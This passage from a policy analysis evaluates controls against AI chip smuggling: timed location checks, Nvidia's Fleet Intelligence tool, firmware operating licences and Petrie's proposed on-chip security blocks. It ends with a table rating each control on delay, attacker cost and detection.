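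Timed location checks have already worked in a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, which used ordinary rented cloud servers as the known points, so it is hard to argue that they are infeasible. It is fairer to object that they are untested against cheating. The demonstration shows that the checks can confirm a chip's location when its owner is honest, but measuring how often they catch a dishonest owner would require a trial in which a skilled team tries to move chips unnoticed.

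Congress has considered asking for better evidence. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have officials analyse the costs of possible mechanisms and recommend a set that detects smuggling effectively. CBO says the March version of the Act also requires a report to Congress on how well the mechanisms work. The agency expects the department to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, costing $12 million from 2026 to 2031. If those ten investigated only the 1,000 silent chips in the example, each would have 100 cases a month.

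### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. The operator of a data centre installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program reports on the chips to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The program can read data from the chips but not control them. When the tool was still in development, an Nvidia official said it would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

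Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought the tool was unlikely to do much against smuggling as long as operators could decline to install it. Nvidia has since made it compulsory for some customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that by early November 2026, cloud companies in South-East Asia had to take part in the monitoring to become official Nvidia partners, a status that gives them preferred access to chips.

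On 30 November Nvidia went further and announced that it would require the tool at some neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States, CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The companies will use it to show the identity and location of their chips during audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, IANS reports. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery. Together, the tool and the visits are close to the combination CSET recommends.

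Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, so it can hardly still claim that tracking is infeasible. But 100,000 is about half a percent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. TecnoAndroid points out that the number doesn't measure how well the tool works against diversion. It also says Nvidia has given neither a start date for the requirement nor details of how audits will check location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia hasn't said what happens to a company that refuses.

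Fleet Intelligence works on Hopper chips, including the H100, but TecnoAndroid reports that it provides cryptographic attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. An owner could probably fake a report from an H100 more easily than one from those newer chips. The requirement may also miss a shell company that buys through a reseller and never describes itself as a cloud provider.

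American and Singaporean authorities have investigated whether the Singapore company Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. Tom's Hardware quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying that Nvidia had looked at all of Megaspeed's installations and "counted every one" of the chips. Even a perfect count shows only where the chips were on the day of the count. Regular checks would add a log of signed replies from each chip, showing where it had been between counts.

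### A licence check in firmware

The Chip Security Act would help officials locate chips but not require anyone to disable them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that nothing in the Act requires mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing stops a device from working outside a permitted area. Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* reports that earlier proposals of both kinds stalled or became much weaker after the industry objected to their cost, reliability and possible effect on foreign sales.

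In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write two sets of rules, one for tracking chips and one for preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. The start-up rule would have made an operating licence compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsored later that month, covers only location.

The quickest way to introduce operating licences would be through firmware, using the security hardware that AI chips already have. Petrie proposed this approach before writing *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. All chips of the same model would run the same licence-checking program, so a flaw in it would probably lead to a class break.

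Refusing to renew licences for chips without the latest fix would protect only the chips that the smuggler had not yet unlocked. Once he has disabled the check on a chip, he never needs another licence for it, so he can ignore the fix.

Nobody has tested a firmware licence for AI chips against a serious attacker, so any estimate of how long it would last is a guess. The median consumer system lasted 45 months, mostly against hobbyists. One to two years seems a reasonable assumption against a well-funded team. If the value of using a chip halves every year, a licence that lasted that long would deny the attacker 52 to 77 percent of the chip's lifetime value, but only for chips delivered at the start.

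### Thousands of locks on one chip

In September 2025 Petrie proposed replacing the single check with thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a minor but necessary part of the chip's work, such as sending data left or right. It has a counter that starts at zero when the chip powers on and goes down by one with each operation. Whenever the counter is at zero, the block doesn't do its part and the chip's calculations go wrong.

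To refill the counter, the block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing body. The licensing body signs the number, and the block checks the signature and adds to its counter. As in a location check, the new random number prevents the owner from reusing an old reply. But the block stores only a public key, so it has no secret to protect.

Voltage glitching, which eventually defeated the Xbox One, would be much harder here. Gaasedelen needed two successful glitches in one startup, but someone attacking a chip with 1,000 blocks would need 1,000. Even if each glitch independently had a 99 percent chance of working, all 1,000 would work in only about one in 23,000 attempts (0.99^1000). Cutting or rewiring the circuits would require thousands of precise edits on every chip, and each edit could ruin it.

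Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. He calculated this from published circuit designs and has not reported a prototype. The figure covers the blocks' area but not the extra design work, and Petrie acknowledges that adding them could complicate the chip's layout.

To guard against a mistake that all the blocks share, Petrie suggests putting several designs on each chip, including some that don't rely on public-key cryptography. But the alternatives he describes need a secret inside the block, a weakness that the main design avoids.

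A thief who stole the licensing body's private key could issue licences for every chip that accepts it. The matching public key is part of the circuit, so the maker could not replace it on chips already sold. Petrie recommends giving each batch of chips a different key and requiring several organisations to approve a licence together. These precautions protect an office and its computers, which is easier than protecting a chip in a smuggler's laboratory.

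Thousands of blocks also give an honest customer's chip thousands of ways to fail. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly refusing to work during the chip's life, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one fault. For a million chips at $30,000 each, that would put $300 million of hardware at risk. Petrie thinks makers can control this risk with the methods they already use for other parts of a chip. A power cut would also cause problems, because it resets every counter to zero, and a data centre that lost its internet connection at the same time would have to get new licences some other way.

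Most of the system has not been built. Chip makers would have to add the blocks to their designs and check that no calculation can bypass them. Independent engineers would have to take apart a sample of finished chips to look for hidden changes. The licensing body would need a service that rarely fails. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each receive two licences per block per day, or two billion a day in total.

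Chip makers typically need two to three years to make a major design change, according to Transformer. If a redesign started in January 2027, the first chips with a lock might arrive in 2029 or 2030, and older chips would still have none. The older chips' share of total computing power would shrink quickly if the combined computing power of Nvidia chips kept doubling every ten months, the rate in a study that Petrie cites. At that rate, two years after every new chip had the lock, chips without it would provide about 19 percent of the total. But a smuggler needs only enough old chips for his own purposes, even if they are a small share of the world's supply.

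### Using a licence as the response to an alarm

Even an unbreakable operating licence would not by itself stop a smuggler. He could ship the chips to Shenzhen, email their random numbers to his shell company in Malaysia and have it request licences as usual. A licence that is valid for days doesn't depend on a quick reply, so the licensing body would not notice that the chips were elsewhere and would keep approving them until it learned that they had moved.

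A location check could detect that a chip had left Malaysia, and an expiring licence could disable the chip without relying on foreign police or a new inspection. If licences lasted seven days and each renewal required a timed reply from the right place, the chip would stop working within a week of leaving. To keep using it, a smuggler would have to break the lock or fake the location.

Combining location checks with operating licences also makes false alarms more harmful. An exporter can settle a wrong location report with a phone call, but a wrong report that stopped 2,400 chips would cost an honest customer a lot of money. The licensing body would probably have to allow time for an appeal, during which a smuggler could also keep using his chips.

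### What carries over from consumer devices

The buyers of AI chips differ from console owners in ways that affect how much the consumer record can predict:

- Smugglers and governments can spend far more than console hackers, who mostly worked in their spare time. The survival times of consumer systems are therefore probably too long for AI chips with similar protection.
- A smuggler has the chip in his own hands, as a console owner does, but he can also afford to ruin dozens of chips while he looks for a method that works on the rest.
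- A modified console could go on playing copied games offline for years, but a chip whose licence lasts a week would stop within days unless the smuggler broke the lock or obtained a renewal.
- Someone who wants to play a copied game may put up with a console that often fails to start, but a company training an AI model needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks. If each of 10,000 unlocked chips failed once every 1,000 days, its engineers would have to deal with ten failures a day.

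The table rates each control on the three tests. High confidence means new evidence is unlikely to change the verdict, and low confidence means one good trial or one published attack could reverse it.

| Control | Test | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Delay | Somebody may learn to fake replies within a few years, but earlier alarms keep their value | Low |
| Location check | Attacker cost | Almost nothing to silence a chip; unknown to fake its replies | High for silencing, low for faking |
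| Location check | Detection | Good for large removals from a working site; slow for chips diverted in transit; none for remote use | Medium |
| Firmware licence | Delay | Perhaps one to two years against a well-funded team | Low |
| Firmware licence | Attacker cost | High for the research, then close to zero per chip if the flaw is in shared code | Medium |
| Firmware licence | Detection | Weak without a location check, because a shell company can keep requesting licences | High |
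| Embedded licence | Delay | Possibly the chip's whole working life, if the blocks share no flaw | Very low, with no prototype |
| Embedded licence | Attacker cost | Very high per chip for physical attacks; close to zero with a shared flaw or a stolen licensing key | Low |
| Embedded licence | Detection | As weak as for a firmware licence without a location check | High |
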